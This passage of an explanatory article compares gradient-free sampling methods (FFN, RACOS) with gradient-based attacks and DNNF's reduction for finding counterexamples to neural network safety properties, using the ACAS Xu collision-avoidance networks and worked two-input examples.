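# Sampling without gradients to find inputs that violate a neural network's safety property, compared with gradient-based attacks

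## Safety properties, counterexamples and the search problem

A safety property of a neural network requires every input in a given region to produce an acceptable output. An input in the region that produces an unacceptable output is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the property. Engineers who want to use networks in aircraft, cars or medical software need to know whether any counterexamples exist. They can use a verifier, which tries to prove that the property holds across the whole region, or a falsifier, which runs the network on one input after another to search for a counterexample and doesn't attempt a proof. Falsifiers differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Some draw inputs at random and concentrate later draws where earlier outputs came closest to a violation. Others compute the derivative of the output with respect to the input and use it to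 decide which direction to move the input.

### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network with n inputs and m outputs is a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, made up of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the preceding layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function, which is a function of one variable. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed during a property check. Without activation functions, the layers would reduce to one linear formula, and questions about the outputs would be easy to answer.

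The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh is a smooth curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A step function jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat elsewhere. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) defines a piecewise linear function as one made of finitely many straight pieces, which may be disconnected. ReLU and the step function meet this definition, but sigmoid and tanh do not.

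A safety property consists of a box D, which gives each input a lower and an upper bound, and a condition φ on the outputs. In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, Das and Mohalik (2021) build φ by using "and" and "or" to join comparisons between two outputs or between an output and a constant. The network f is safe with respect to the property if and only if φ holds of f(x) for every x in D.

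This form includes the robustness of image classifiers, which much of the literature on attacks treats separately. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) note in *SpecRepair* that robustness is the special case in which D is a small box around one known input and φ requires the desired class to keep the highest score.

### Falsification and proof

Falsification is the search for an x in D such that f(x) violates φ. Das and Mohalik describe their falsifier, FFN, as sound but not complete, which is true of every method that only searches.

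The search is sound because every counterexample it reports is a real one. Anyone can check this with a single query, meaning one evaluation of the network on one input, by confirming that the input lies in D and that the output violates φ. They don't need to trust the search or know how it worked. The annual competition for verification tools relies on this check. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, when one tool claims a proof and another claims a violation, the tool that claims the violation has the burden of proof. The organisers discard the output it reports and rerun its input in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing stored networks.

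The one-query check is decisive unless the output is very close to the boundary of φ, where rounding differences can put it on one side in one program and on the other side in another. Earlier editions of the competition tolerated slight violations of the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

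A falsifier is incomplete because it can stop without finding a counterexample that exists. FFN stops after 60 seconds, or earlier if its sampling box becomes tiny, and neither outcome proves that the property holds. Using gradients does not remove this limitation. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepSafe* that failed attacks on image classifiers, including gradient-based attacks, provide no guarantee, while verification can provide one but is typically slower.

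Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample. Verification papers often write SAT for "a counterexample exists" and UNSAT for "none exists". Many tools combine search with proof. NNV, an entrant in the 2026 competition, tries a fixed number of sampled inputs before it attempts a proof, and Bauer-Marquart and colleagues call a verifier only after their quick search finds no counterexample.

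This order makes sense because proof can take a lot of computation. A ReLU neuron has two states, active (it outputs its input unchanged) and inactive (it outputs 0). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard linear-programming solver can quickly determine whether the property holds for that combination of states. But a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a naive verifier might have to check them all.

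Cleverer verifiers avoid most of this work in practice, but probably none can avoid it in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all instances. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause whose three terms have the values a, b and c, a small piece of network computes

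1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Add up these values over all k clauses and the sum reaches k exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole list. Now take the property "the output stays below k". Its counterexamples are the satisfying assignments, so a fast general method for finding counterexamples would also be a fast general method for 3-SAT. (Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs some extra neurons to hold them close to 0 or 1.)

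Sälzer and Lange found gaps in this proof and repaired them. One gap concerned the other half of the claim, that a correct guess is quick to check. Running the network on a guessed input is quick only if the input doesn't take an enormous number of digits to write. Katz and colleagues had not bounded the number of digits needed, so Sälzer and Lange proved a bound. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes tractable if the number of piecewise linear neurons has a fixed limit, but this helps little with networks of practical size.

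These results bear on falsification as well as proof, because the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Falsifiers are fast because they may stop without an answer, whereas a complete verifier has to run until it has one.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the evidence on falsification comes from neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system determines whether and how sharply the aircraft should turn when another aircraft (the intruder) is near. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 MB. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of these networks, and researchers have used them as a benchmark ever since.

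There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and its outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers pick the highest, so the properties are easy to misread.

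Katz and colleagues defined ten properties. Properties 1 and 2 apply to the same input region, in which the intruder is far away (at least 55,947.691 feet, or about 17 km) and much slower than one's own aircraft. Property 1 requires that the score for clear of conflict be at most 1,500. Property 2 requires that this score never be the highest of the five, which would make clear of conflict the worst option. Properties 3 and 4 require that clear of conflict not be the best option when the intruder is directly ahead. Each of the remaining six properties concerns one network. Property 7, for example, forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large.

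In the original results, Reluplex took 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, to prove property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. It found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The 2026 competition still includes the benchmark, with time limits that add up to six hours for all 186 combinations of network and property, an average of a little under two minutes each.

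A counterexample shows that a network violates a property as written, but engineers still have to judge whether the violation puts the aircraft in danger. The violations of property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address it.

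These networks are also small by current standards. Each has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, while the largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. A method that does well on ACAS Xu may not do well on a network that large.

### A two-input example

Das and Mohalik illustrate FFN on a much smaller network, with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The box is x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, and the property is that the output stays below 15. They give the output for four inputs: (4, 2) gives 8, (6, 4) gives 14, (5, 4) gives 13 and (6, 5) gives 16. The formula x₁ + 2·x₂ fits all four.

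A simple network with two hidden neurons computes this formula on the box. One neuron returns ReLU(x₁), the other returns ReLU(x₂), and their output weights are 1 and 2. Both inputs are positive everywhere in the box, so both neurons are always active and the output is exactly x₁ + 2·x₂.

The counterexamples are the points of the box where x₁ + 2·x₂ is 15 or more. The line x₁ + 2·x₂ = 15 meets the top edge of the box (x₂ = 5) at x₁ = 5, and it meets the right-hand edge (x₁ = 6) at x₂ = 4.5. It therefore cuts off a triangle in the top right corner, with vertices (5, 5), (6, 5) and (6, 4.5). The sides that meet at the corner have lengths 1 and 0.5, so the area is ½ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The whole box has area 2 × 4 = 8. The violating share p, the fraction of the region that consists of counterexamples, is

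p = 0.25 / 8 = 1/32.

The simplest falsifier draws points uniformly from the box until one lands in the triangle. Let E be the average number of draws it needs. The first draw uses one query and misses with probability 1 − p, in which case the search still needs E more draws on average. Hence E = 1 + (1 − p)·E, which gives E = 1/p, or 32 draws in the example. About half of runs succeed within 22 draws, and roughly one in twenty needs more than 94.

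The average number of draws that uniform sampling needs depends only on p. The shape of the violating part, the activation function and the number of layers matter only if they change p. The same is true of the number of inputs, but its effect on p can be very large. If the counterexamples fill half the range of each of five inputs, p is again 1/32 and the average is again 32 draws. With 30 inputs instead of five, p is about one in a billion.

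Uniform sampling also ignores how close each output is to a violation. The outputs 8 at (4, 2) and 14 at (6, 4) both satisfy the property, but 8 is seven short of a violation and 14 is only one short. A search can use this difference once φ is expressed as a single number to raise or lower. Researchers disagree about how best to do this. Das and Mohalik still sample, but they use the outputs already seen to decide where to sample next, so they need only the network's outputs. Others use gradient-based attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the derivative and returns to the box after each one. They argue that the derivative directly shows which way to move. In the example, it is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so both inputs should increase. A third group would run both kinds of search before attempting a proof.

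## Turning a property into a number to optimise

A search needs an objective to tell which of two safe inputs is closer to a violation. The objective is a single number that the search computes from the network's outputs and tries to raise or lower.

Sometimes the property φ already limits a single number. ACAS Xu property 1 requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1,500, so a search can try to raise that score above 1,500. The other nine properties compare outputs with one another, usually several at once, and methods differ in how they reduce these comparisons to one number. FFN tracks one output and ignores the rest. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues combine all the comparisons into one signed number. DNNF, a tool from the University of Virginia, turns the property into a two-class classification problem by adding layers to the network.

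### FFN: push one output

Das and colleagues choose the objective from the form of φ. If φ is a single comparison oᵢ ≤ oⱼ between two outputs, FFN maximises oᵢ, although they note that minimising oⱼ would also be possible. If the comparison is oᵢ ≥ oⱼ, FFN minimises oᵢ. When φ has several comparisons with the same output on the left and the same direction, FFN optimises that output, whether "and" or "or" joins the comparisons. When φ contains two such groups with different outputs on the left, FFN can search on either output or both. For other formulas, FFN works through the comparisons one at a time.

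Property 2 says that clear of conflict (COC) must not have the highest score. With WL, WR, SL and SR for the weak and strong turns, it reads

(COC < SR) or (COC < WR) or (COC < SL) or (COC < WL).

COC is on the left every time, with "<", so FFN maximises COC. But a counterexample needs COC to be at least as high as all four of the other scores, and raising COC achieves this only if the others don't rise with it. Here are invented scores for four inputs:

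| Input | COC | WL | WR | SL | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 92 |
| B | 40 | 42 | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| C | 39 | 36 | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 55 |

Only C violates the property, because 39 is the highest of its five scores. B misses a violation by 2 points, A by 15 and D by 20. FFN ranks the inputs by the COC column alone, so it puts A first, then D, then B, and the counterexample C last. If FFN drew C, it would still stop and report it, because it checks the whole of φ on every input it draws. But it may never draw C, because it concentrates its later samples around A.

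The rule also treats "and" and "or" the same way. Property 10 requires COC to have the lowest score, which is the same four comparisons joined by "and", and FFN again maximises COC. An input violates property 10 if its COC score reaches the lowest of the other scores, but violates property 2 only if it reaches the highest. Input B, whose COC score of 40 is above three of the others, satisfies property 2 but would violate property 10 if it lay in that property's region.

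Property 7 forbids strong turns. Since the system picks the lowest score, some other advisory must score lower than both strong turns:

(SR > COC and SL > COC) or (SR > WL and SL > WL) or (SR > WR and SL > WR).

Das and colleagues use only SR, the first variable in the formula. They list the objective as minimising SR, as their rule for ">" implies, although they write "maximization" in one sentence of the text. Minimising makes more sense, because the network selects strong right when its score is low.

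That leaves strong left without guidance. Suppose an input has the scores COC 50, WL 47, WR 52, SL 45 and SR 60. The input is a counterexample because strong left has the lowest score, but FFN would rank it poorly because its SR score is the highest of the five. A separate search on SL would provide the missing guidance, and the rule for two groups suggests something similar, but the reported experiment did not include one. FFN did find a counterexample to property 7, but it seems to have done so unreliably, since the property is missing from a list of every case in which FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs. The choice of output may be the reason, or counterexamples may be rare in that region.

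FFN's objective for Property 8 has a similar weakness. The property requires either COC or weak left to have the lowest score, so a counterexample needs some other advisory to score lower than both. FFN only tries to raise COC's score, so weak left may still have the lowest.

### The satisfaction function

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compute their number from every comparison in φ, so they don't have to choose an output. They first published the method as *DeepOpt* and later retitled the paper *SpecRepair*. *DeepOpt* only searched for counterexamples and left training on them for future work. *SpecRepair* also trains on them, to repair the network.

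Their satisfaction function follows the structure of φ. It is built so that a negative value means a violation, and the rules for the parts of the formula are:

- a ≤ b becomes b − a
- a ≥ b becomes a − b
- "P and Q" becomes the smaller of the values of P and Q
- "P or Q" becomes the larger of the values of P and Q

The difference b − a is negative exactly when a ≤ b fails. An "and" fails when either part fails, so it takes the smaller of the two parts' numbers, which is negative when either number is. An "or" fails only when both parts fail, so it takes the larger, which is negative only when both numbers are. Applying these rules from the inside outwards therefore gives a number with the correct sign for a formula of any size.

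Strict comparisons need a little care when a = b, because a < b is then false but the difference is 0 rather than negative. A tool can handle this by shifting the comparison by a tiny amount.

For property 2, the function is the highest of the other four scores (SR, WR, SL and WL) minus the COC score. This gives 15 for A, 2 for B, −1 for C and 20 for D. A search that lowers this number ranks C first and B second, which is the correct order.

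Now take the property 7 counterexample that FFN ranks poorly, with COC 50, WL 47, WR 52, SL 45 and SR 60:

- The COC bracket gives the smaller of 60 − 50 and 45 − 50, which is −5.
- The WL bracket gives the smaller of 60 − 47 and 45 − 47, which is −2.
- The WR bracket gives the smaller of 60 − 52 and 45 − 52, which is −7.

The largest of the three is −2, so the property is violated. If SL were 49 instead of 45, the brackets would give −1, 2 and −3, and the result would be 2. The input would then be safe by a narrow margin, since lowering SL by slightly more than 2 points would create a violation.

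The number also keeps falling after it passes zero, so a search can continue until it finds a violation with some margin. This is useful because a borderline counterexample found with one program may satisfy the property in another that rounds differently.

In principle any optimiser can minimise the function. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built their search around SHGO, an existing global optimisation algorithm, and it treats the network as a black box. For properties 7 and 8 they split the formula into simpler parts and searched each part separately. Even when the function has the right sign everywhere, it can be hard to minimise. A single pass of their search found counterexamples to property 2 on 30 of the 35 networks that have them, and the other five networks required extra rounds of splitting and refinement.

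### DNNF: make a violation look like a change of class

Researchers developed most gradient-based attacks for image classifiers. The software checks whether a small change to an image can make the classifier pick another class, and property 2 does not have that form. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) change the network instead of the attack. Their tool, DNNF, adds layers before and after the original network so that any violation of φ appears as a change of class.

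DNNF first negates the property φ, so that the formula describes violations. It then rewrites the negation in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a set of comparisons that must all hold. Every alternative is one way to violate the property, and DNNF builds a separate network for each.

One example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. It takes a camera image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The property requires the angle to stay between −5 and 5 degrees if the probability is at most 0.1. With a probability that low, an angle either below −5 or above 5 violates the property, so DNNF builds two networks, one for each case.

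The negation of property 2 has a single alternative, in which the score for COC is at least as high as each of the other four scores. Negating property 7 gives three brackets with two choices in each, and expanding them mechanically produces 2³ = 8 alternatives. Two of these are enough to cover every violation: either the score for strong right is no higher than the score for any of the three permitted advisories, or the score for strong left is. A formula with 20 such brackets would expand to more than a million alternatives, so it matters how the user writes the property.

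In front of the original network, DNNF places a layer that takes a number zᵢ between 0 and 1 for each input and stretches it to the permitted range, from lᵢ to uᵢ:

xᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ)·zᵢ.

Attack software can then treat the inputs like pixel values. In the two-input example from Das and colleagues, x₁ = 4 + 2z₁ and x₂ = 1 + 4z₂, so the output x₁ + 2·x₂ becomes 6 + 2z₁ + 8z₂. The slopes rise from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 8 because each is now measured over the full width of its input's range. This helps when the inputs have different units, because a step of 0.1 is a tenth of the range whether the input is a distance in feet or an angle in radians.

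Behind the network come two more layers. Let y be the list of outputs, and write each comparison in the chosen alternative as aⱼ·y ≤ bⱼ, where aⱼ is a list of coefficients and bⱼ is a constant. The added hidden layer has one ReLU neuron per comparison, and the last layer adds up their values:

s(y) = ReLU(a₁·y − b₁) + … + ReLU(aₖ·y − bₖ).

Each neuron returns the amount by which its comparison fails, or 0 if the comparison holds. The sum is 0 exactly when every comparison in the alternative holds, making the input a counterexample. The last layer also has a second output that is always 0. For every network that DNNF builds, the new property is that s must stay above this second output. If an attack finds a z that violates the new property, the first layer's formula converts that z into a counterexample to the original property.

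Strict comparisons need a shift here too. Shriver and colleagues replace "< b" with "≤ b′", where b′ is the largest floating-point number below b. This wouldn't work for real numbers, because there is no largest real number below b.

Since s is never negative, it can't drop below the second output, so every violation is a tie between the two outputs. Attack software that only looks for a changed label might miss a violation if it resolves ties in favour of the first class. When Shriver and colleagues connected TensorFuzz, which generates inputs at random, they had it check whether the first output was at most the second.

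The original property holds if and only if the new property holds for all the networks, so the reduction works for verifiers as well as attacks. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) use it in *DNNV* to run verifiers on properties they don't accept directly. In their example, whenever a clothing classifier labels an image a coat, it must score pullover at least as high as sneaker. The verifier MIPVerify accepts only robustness properties, so it cannot take this rule as written, but it can take the reduced form. For verifiers that work with output values instead of classes, DNNV's documentation page *Property Reduction* gives a variant that requires only that s stay above 0.

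### What the sum keeps and loses

For property 2, s is the sum of ReLU(WL − COC), ReLU(WR − COC), ReLU(SL − COC) and ReLU(SR − COC). Input A gives 15 + 10 + 5 + 12 = 42, B gives 2, C gives 0 and D gives 20.

The sum s adds up the shortfalls of all the comparisons that still fail. If SR at input A fell from 92 to 81, s would fall from 42 to 31, but the satisfaction function would stay at 15 because WL would still be the highest score. A search on s can therefore use partial progress that does not change the satisfaction function.

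ReLU discards the margin on comparisons that already hold. It returns 0 whether COC is ahead of weak right by 10 points or by a hundredth of a point, so the search can't detect that its next step might reverse that comparison. s is also 0 at every counterexample, so it doesn't guide a search away from the boundary. The satisfaction function, by contrast, gives −1 at C and would give −30 at a much clearer violation.

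Adding shortfalls also mixes units. In the DroNet alternative with an angle below −5, suppose one image gives an angle of −6 degrees and a collision probability of 0.6. The angle is already in the violating range and the probability is 0.5 too high, so s is 0.5. Another image gives −3 degrees and a probability of 0.05, so only the angle falls short, by 2 degrees, and s is 2. The first image appears four times as close to a violation only because one degree counts as much as the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Multiplying one of the comparisons by a positive constant can change this ranking without changing which inputs are counterexamples. The satisfaction function has the same weakness because it compares the same differences.

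### What samplers and gradient-based attacks need

FFN's sampler uses the objective just to sort its samples into better and worse ones, so only the order of the values matters. For property 1, all three constructions put safe inputs in the same order, so the choice between them makes no difference to the sampler. For property 2, the orders differ. FFN's order for the three safe inputs, from best to worst, is A, D, B. The satisfaction function gives B, A, D, and DNNF's sum gives B, D, A.

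Ranking A first is hard to defend when B is only 2 points from a violation. The order of A and D is less clear. A fails all four comparisons by moderate amounts, while D fails one by a larger amount. Which of them is nearer to a counterexample depends on how easily the network's outputs change, and none of these numbers measures that.

FFN's sampler could rank its samples by the satisfaction function or by s instead of by a single output, which would take a few subtractions per query. An experiment that compares FFN with attacks run through DNNF therefore varies both the objective and the search method, and either could cause a difference in the results.

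Gradient-based attacks also need slopes. Following the slope of a single output, COC, at A raises COC even if WL rises faster. The satisfaction function's slope at A is the slope of WL − COC, so it depends on both scores, but not on the other three until one of them overtakes WL, when the slope can change abruptly. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues think these abrupt changes affect their own search, because a network with more outputs has more places where they can occur. They give this as the reason their search did better on images when it aimed for one particular wrong class than when any wrong class would do.

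DNNF's sum combines the slopes of all the comparisons that still fail. At least one comparison fails at any safe input, so the added ReLU neurons cannot all be inactive and flatten the objective before the search reaches a violation. The slopes of two failing comparisons can still cancel out if satisfying one makes the other worse.

Many attacks on classifiers try to raise the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how little probability a classifier gives to the correct class, instead of following the slope of s itself. With outputs s and 0, that loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its slope with respect to s has size 1/(1 + eˢ). This is about 0.12 at B, where s is 2, and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ at A, where s is 42. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so a program that computes this slope as a probability minus 1 will get exactly 0 at A. PGD would then stay at A,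 even though s has a usable slope there. Dividing all the weights in the last layer by 10 would reduce s at A to 4.2 and increase the size of the loss's slope to about 0.015, without changing which inputs are counterexamples.

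## The case for sampling: learning where to look from good and bad samples

A sampler runs the network on a batch of inputs, compares the outputs and uses the comparison to choose the next batch. It never computes a slope, so it would not get stuck at input A as PGD does.

Das and Mohalik chose sampling partly because a gradient-based search has to compute the partial derivatives of a complicated non-linear function. With ReLU, these derivatives don't exist everywhere, because ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of 0. Sampling uses only the network's outputs, so they conclude that FFN can run on a network with any activation function.

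They also see an advantage over plain random testing, which doesn't use safe samples to guide later ones. They would run FFN first to find unsafe networks quickly, then run a verifier on the rest.

The argument for sampling is strongest where nobody can compute a derivative. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) test adaptive cruise control by simulating a line of cars behind a malicious driver, who tries to make the others crash without being involved in the collision. They score each simulated drive with a signed number, much like the satisfaction function of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues. But this number isn't a smooth function of the throttle and brake commands, so there is no gradient to follow.

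In *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to, say, a loan application that would turn a rejection into an approval. Their problem has the same form as falsification, since they want an input whose output meets a given condition. They can query the model but can't look inside it, so they too search without gradients. They save queries by concentrating on a few important features.

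An ACAS Xu network isn't a black box in either sense. Anyone who has the file can compute the network's derivatives, except at the corners. Sampling is therefore optional for networks like these, and the case for it has to rest on how quickly and how often it finds violations.

A search like FFN's uses only the order of the objective's values, so it may not need the values themselves. *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification* (2018) notes that such a search can use pairwise comparisons or rankings instead.

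### RACOS: a new random box for every sample

Yu, Qian and Hu (2016), in *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification*, introduced the method that FFN adapts. They observed that many derivative-free optimisers build a model of where the good points are, sample from the model and then update it. Their model is a classifier, which divides the region into a good part and a bad part. In RACOS (randomised coordinate shrinking), the good part is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, so the program can sample from it easily by drawing each coordinate separately between its two bounds.

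RACOS works as follows:

1. Draw m points uniformly from the whole region and compute the objective at each. Yu and colleagues used m = 100.
2. Label the best point positive and all the others negative.
3. Learn a random box that contains the positive point and none of the negative ones.
4. With probability λ = 0.95, draw a new point from this box. Otherwise, draw it from the whole region.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with a new box each time, until there are m new points. Then compute their objective values and return to step 2 with the new batch.

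In step 3, the box starts as the whole region. RACOS picks a coordinate and a negative point at random, then draws a number uniformly between the negative and positive points' values on that coordinate. It cuts the box at this number and keeps the side that contains the positive point. It repeats this until the box contains no negative points.

RACOS then shrinks the box further. It fixes randomly chosen coordinates at the positive point's values until only M of them are free to vary. Yu and colleagues set M = 1 in all their experiments, which reduces the box to a line segment through the best point, parallel to one axis. About 19 out of 20 new points are therefore copies of the best point with one coordinate changed. (The number of positives, the probability λ and M are all settings that a user can change in the published code, *RACOS*.)

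RACOS learns a crude classifier. *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it a radical departure from the aim of learning an accurate one. But RACOS doesn't need accuracy everywhere. It needs small boxes that often overlap the best part of the region. Randomness helps with the overlap because random boxes make different mistakes, whereas a fixed rule might exclude the same good area every time.

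A short formula shows when the boxes help. Let p be the violating share of the whole region, as before, and let q be the average violating share of the learned boxes. A new sample is then a counterexample with probability

(1 − λ)·p + λ·q.

Yu and colleagues use the same expression in their bound on the number of queries, which they show to be polynomial for objectives that meet a continuity condition. With λ = 0, the method is uniform sampling. With any larger λ, it beats uniform sampling exactly when q is greater than p. If every box misses the counterexamples, q is 0, but each sample still has a 0.05·p chance of finding one, a twentieth of the chance under uniform sampling. In the two-input example, where p is 1/32, each sample's chance is then 1 in 640.

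What makes q large? Suppose a box fills a fraction v of the region's volume and contains a fraction η of the counterexamples. Its violating share is η·p/v, so it improves on uniform sampling when η is greater than v. A box half the size of the region is worth having if it keeps more than half of the counterexamples. Han and colleagues build their analysis of these methods on η, which they call the shattering rate. (A line segment has no volume, so with M = 1 one has to measure the violating part of the segment directly.)

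In the earlier two-input example, the output is x₁ + 2·x₂ and a violation needs an output of 15 or more. Suppose the samples are (4, 2), with output 8, (5, 4), with output 13, and (6, 4), which is the best with output 14. If RACOS picks x₁ and the negative point (5, 4), and cuts at x₁ = 5.4, the box then runs from 5.4 to 6 in x₁ and from 1 to 5 in x₂. This cut also excludes (4, 2), so no more cuts are needed.

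With M = 1, RACOS next fixes one of the two coordinates. If it fixes x₁ at 6, the points with x₂ of at least 4.5 are counterexamples, and they make up 1/8 of the segment. If it fixes x₂ at 4, the output can't exceed 14 and the segment has no counterexamples. The two cases are equally likely, so q is 1/16. Each sample's chance of being a counterexample is 0.05/32 + 0.95/16, or about 0.061, which is nearly twice the 0.031 for uniform sampling. A segment with no counterexamples wastes only one query, because the next sample gets a new box.

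### FFN: one box, carried forward

FFN keeps the idea of learning a box from good and bad samples, but its loop is simpler:

1. Draw 30 samples per network input uniformly from the current box, which is the whole region D at the start. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs, this is 150 samples.
2. Run the network on each sample and check φ. If φ fails, report the counterexample and stop.
3. Stop if every side of the box is at most 10⁻⁶ wide.
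4. Add the best sample from earlier rounds to the batch. Label the k samples with the best values of the target output positive and the rest negative.
5. Pick one input xᵢ and one positive sample at random. For each negative sample, draw a number between its value of xᵢ and the positive sample's value, and move the lower or upper bound of xᵢ to that number.
6. Return to step 1 with the smaller box.

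The whole search has a limit of 60 seconds.

FFN uses 30 samples per input in every round, a figure for which Das and Mohalik cite the RACOS paper. In several of the RACOS experiments, however, 30 queries per variable was the limit for the whole problem, and each round used 100 samples regardless of the number of variables.

FFN drops two parts of RACOS that protect it from bad boxes. One is sampling from the whole region. FFN instead draws every new sample from the current box, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Each sample then succeeds with probability q, which is zero if the box contains no counterexamples.

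The other is relearning from the full space. RACOS starts each box from the whole region and uses that box for one sample. FFN learns one box per round and starts the next from there, so anything it cuts away stays excluded for the rest of the run. FFN also leaves out the step that fixes all but M coordinates, although this matters less. The inputs it doesn't pick keep their current ranges and may be picked in later rounds.

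Carrying the box forward lets the gains from good cuts multiply. If each round doubles the share of inputs in the box that violate the property, ten rounds multiply it by about a thousand. If uniform sampling would need a million draws to find a violation, sampling from the final box would then need about a thousand, plus the draws used to find the box.

The published description of FFN is inconsistent about what happens when the box becomes tiny. In the pseudocode, the program ends. In the account of the experiments, FFN changes the random seed and repeats the process until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. These restarts matter because they are FFN's only way to return to an area it has cut away. They partly serve the same purpose as the 5% of samples that RACOS draws from the whole region.

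A larger discrepancy is in step 5, which Das and Mohalik say removes every negative sample from the search space. In their pseudocode, each negative sample overwrites the bound that the previous one set. Suppose the positive sample is (6, 4), the chosen input is x₁, and the loop handles (5, 4) before (4, 2). The first negative might move the lower bound to 5.7. For the second, the loop draws a new lower bound between 4 and 6, perhaps 4.5, which puts (5, 4) back in the search space. To remove every negative, the loop would have to keep the higher of the old and new lower bounds, and the lower of the old and new upper bounds.

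These two versions shrink the box at very different speeds. Suppose there are 150 samples, spread evenly along the chosen input. If a round removes every negative, it leaves at most the gap between the positive sample's two nearest neighbours, typically less than 2% of the range. If each negative overwrites the last, only the final one on each side counts, and the round leaves about a quarter of the range on average. The first version therefore narrows the search almost at once to the neighbourhood of one good sample, while the second needs about ten cuts per input to shrink a range from width 1 to width 10⁻⁶. The paper's worked example is consistent with both versions because it happens to handle (4, 2) before (5, 4).

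The pseudocode also has a problem when k is more than 1. FFN may build the box around one positive sample and leave a better one outside it. If it later picks the better sample, the new lower bound can be above the upper bound. This can't happen when k = 1, as in the worked example, because FFN always builds the box around its best sample.

### A good shrink

Das and Mohalik use the same three samples to show how a round works. With k = 1, the positive sample is (6, 4), and the randomly chosen input is x₁.

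For the negative sample (4, 2), FFN draws a number between 4 and 6 and gets 5, which becomes the new lower bound on x₁. The triangle of counterexamples begins at x₁ = 5, so the cut removes none of them. Because the box is now half the size, the share of it that violates the property doubles from 1/32 to 1/16.

For (5, 4), FFN draws a number between 5 and 6 and gets 6, which fixes x₁ at 6. Now only x₂ can vary, from 1 to 5, and every value from 4.5 upwards gives a counterexample, which is 0.5/4, or 1/8, of the range. Uniform sampling now takes 8 queries on average to find a counterexample, compared with 32 in the original box. With three samples per round, as in the example, the chance of finding one in a single round rises from 9% to 33%. Das and Mohalik's example ends when FFN draws (6, 5), whose output is 16.

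The example uses a draw of exactly 6 for convenience, but the gain doesn't depend on it. For any lower bound r between 5 and 6, the violating share is (r − 4)/16, which is between 1/16 and 1/8.

This outcome depends on the choice of x₁, and FFN was equally likely to pick x₂. The negative sample (5, 4) has the same x₂ as the best sample, and the pseudocode moves the upper bound when there is a tie. The upper bound for x₂ would have become 4, the largest output left in the box would have been 6 + 2·4 = 14, and FFN would have cut away every counterexample.

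Exact ties are very rare when the samples are random decimals, but near ties cause the same problem. If the negative sample had been (5, 4.1), the new upper bound would have been between 4 and 4.1, still well below the 4.5 needed for a counterexample.

### A bad shrink

FFN can also lose the counterexamples when the two samples are far apart on the chosen input. Suppose the best sample so far is (4.5, 5), with output 14.5, and a negative sample is (6, 4), with output 14. If FFN picks x₁, it moves the upper bound of x₁ to a number drawn uniformly between 4.5 and 6, because the best sample has the lower x₁ value.

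Every counterexample has an x₁ of at least 5. A cut between 4.5 and 5 therefore removes all of them, and the probability of such a cut is

(5 − 4.5) / (6 − 4.5) = 1/3.

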